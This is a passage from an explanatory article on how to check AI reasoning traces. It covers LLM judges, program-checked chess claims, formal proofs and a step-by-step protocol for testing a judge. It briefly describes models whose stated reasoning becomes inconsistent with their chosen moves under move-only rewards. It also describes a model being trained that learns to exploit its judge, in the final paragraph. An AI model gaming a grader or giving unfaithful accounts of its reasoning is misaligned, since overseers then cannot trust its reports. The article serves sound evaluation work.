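The last column shows the largest change. Three of the four judges scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one only about half the time. Son and colleagues suggest this is because experts write tersely and the judges prefer longer, conventionally formatted solutions. Terse writing matters less if the solution only has to help with the next problem.

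With 70 problems, any single model's gain in the first column could be partly due to chance, but all four models improved. The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had rated above average as a judge but below average by their consequences. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument.

The method only works if the related problem is neither so easy that the model can solve it despite a bad solution, nor so hard that a good solution doesn't help. On easier contest problems, the ordinary judge's top choice was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the consequence-based method. Stronger models will need harder related problems.

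Being useful isn't quite the same as being valid. A solution with the right method and a slip in the last line may help a lot, while a valid proof may depend on a trick that works only for the original problem. Son and colleagues also paid about $600 for each set of problems and solutions. Related problems generated by language models worked in a further test, but language models also produced that test's labels.

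### Checking claims with a program

In some fields, a program can check the reasoning steps themselves. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for chess. Its method trains the model that writes the traces, so it reduces the need for a judge instead of improving one. The model first learns to write its analysis in a fixed format, with claims such as "it captures the pawn on f4" and an estimated chance of winning after each move. A program extracts these claims and checks them against the rules of chess and analysis by the chess engine Stockfish. The model then gets a reward for good moves and accurate claims.

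The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. "Consistent" means that the model recommends the move to which it gave the highest chance of winning.

| Training | Finds the best move | Consistent | Average error in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 0.31 |
| Format, then reward for moves | 53.4% | 72.1% | 0.45 |
| Format, then reward for moves and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 0.22 |

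Rewarding only the moves made the model better at chess but its stated reasoning worse. For a second model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, consistency fell from 97.8% to 31.2%. Rewarding the claims as well prevented this without making the moves worse. The pattern was similar for grade-school mathematics, where 66% of arithmetic steps were correct after training on answers alone and 91% with checked steps.

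True and consistent claims still don't prove that the trace is faithful, because the model could choose a move for reasons it doesn't write down. The program also checks only the kinds of claims its designers included.

Programs make mistakes too, especially when they have to interpret free text. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict rule-based checker and GPT-5.5 compared 997 responses with reference answers. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the checker rejected, and rejected only one that the checker accepted. Errors by the checker, rather than leniency by GPT-5.5, may explain much of this difference. When an author reviewed 22 cases in which the checker had reported that it couldn't read an answer, the checker was wrong in 21. For instance, it failed to recognise a value that matched the reference answer but was written in a different algebraic form.

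### Formal proofs and what they leave open

The strictest check is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, in which a program can verify every inference. A valid proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, and a persuasive style can't influence the result. Programmers can use the same method to prove that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do.

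But the checker doesn't test whether the specification is correct. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

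In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) argues that this problem is worse when a language model writes both the reasoning and the statements that the checker verifies. If a trace claims that a property holds for all whole numbers and the model formalises it only for positive ones, the checker may verify a valid proof of the wrong statement. In one of Yin's case studies, a verifier passed all 42 of its own tests but failed in use because the language model gave it the wrong subproblems to check.

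Yin also distinguishes checking an answer from checking that nothing is missing. Substituting *x* = 2 into *x*² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −2 is another. A formal proof can rule out further solutions if the statement being proved includes the claim that there are none. The paper is mainly conceptual, and the added verification didn't improve accuracy in two of its four case studies.

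Someone also has to translate a trace written in ordinary prose into a formal language before it can be checked. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes automatic translation as brittle. Better tools reduce this problem, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original, which is often much easier than checking the whole proof. Many traces, such as legal or medical advice, depend on facts about the world that no formal proof can establish.

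### Testing a judge before relying on it

A developer can combine methods from these studies to find out whether a judge is good enough for a particular job. The traces should come from the same model and the same kind of task that the judge will grade. For a judge that has to choose the best of four traces for each problem, the test could look like this:

1. Take 200 sound traces and plant one error in each, such as a false step, an invented fact or a missing step. Leave the final answer correct in some of them, and have a person confirm every error.
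2. Have the judge grade the untouched version of each trace in a separate call. Count a pair as solved only if the judge flags the altered version and passes the original.
3. Repeat every call three to five times. Also change things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the traces.
4. Run a judge from a different model family on the same traces, and have an expert look at the cases where the two disagree.
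5. Have experts rank four unaltered traces for each of 100 further problems. Calculate the rank correlation with the judge's scores for each problem separately, then average these correlations.

A judge that catches errors only because it objects to everything will also object to the untouched traces. With 200 untouched traces, a measured false alarm rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 percentage points. The fifth step is necessary because planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own.

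Using a second judge can expose errors that rerunning the first would never reveal. In *MathNet* (2026), four language models graded Claude Opus 4.5's solutions to 35 olympiad-level problems. Its accuracy ranged from 31% to 72% depending on the judge, while human experts put it at 47%. Someone using only one of these judges could have been far off without knowing it.

Two judges can make the same mistakes, which limits what juries can achieve. Peng and colleagues found that the error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports, which they call surprisingly low. If this is the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with the same error rates would overlap by about 4%, and the correlation between the tested judges' errors would be about 0.2. That is well below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found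 for other frontier judges. A second judge can therefore add useful information, but its agreement with the first isn't independent confirmation.

The developer needs many problems to estimate the average correlation in the fifth step. If a judge had no skill, Kendall's tau for four traces without ties would have a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the correlation on a single problem is almost no evidence of the judge's skill. The average would have a 95% interval of about ±0.19 over 25 problems and about ±0.10 over 100. With 100 problems, the developer can calculate the interval from real data by bootstrapping, which means drawing 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recomputing the average. The middle 95% of the averages from a few thousand such draws is the interval. The correlation is undefined for problems on which the experts rate all four traces equally, so the developer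 needs to count those separately.

If the average tau is 0.25, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.35, the judge orders about 62% of pairs correctly, which is better than chance but probably not good enough for a decision about a single trace. If the interval includes zero, it's unclear from the test whether the judge is better than guessing. If the whole interval is below zero, the judge ranks traces backwards on these problems.

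Most of the work is in the expert labeling. Peng and colleagues' annotators needed about 500 hours for 2,458 labels, or about 12 minutes each. At that rate, labeling 400 traces would take about 80 hours, but judging a whole argument may take longer than checking one criterion.

The developer should repeat the test when the judge, its prompt or the model that writes the traces changes. If that model is being trained on the judge's grades, the test should use fresh traces from several points during training, because the model may learn to exploit the judge, as in the study by Liu and colleagues.
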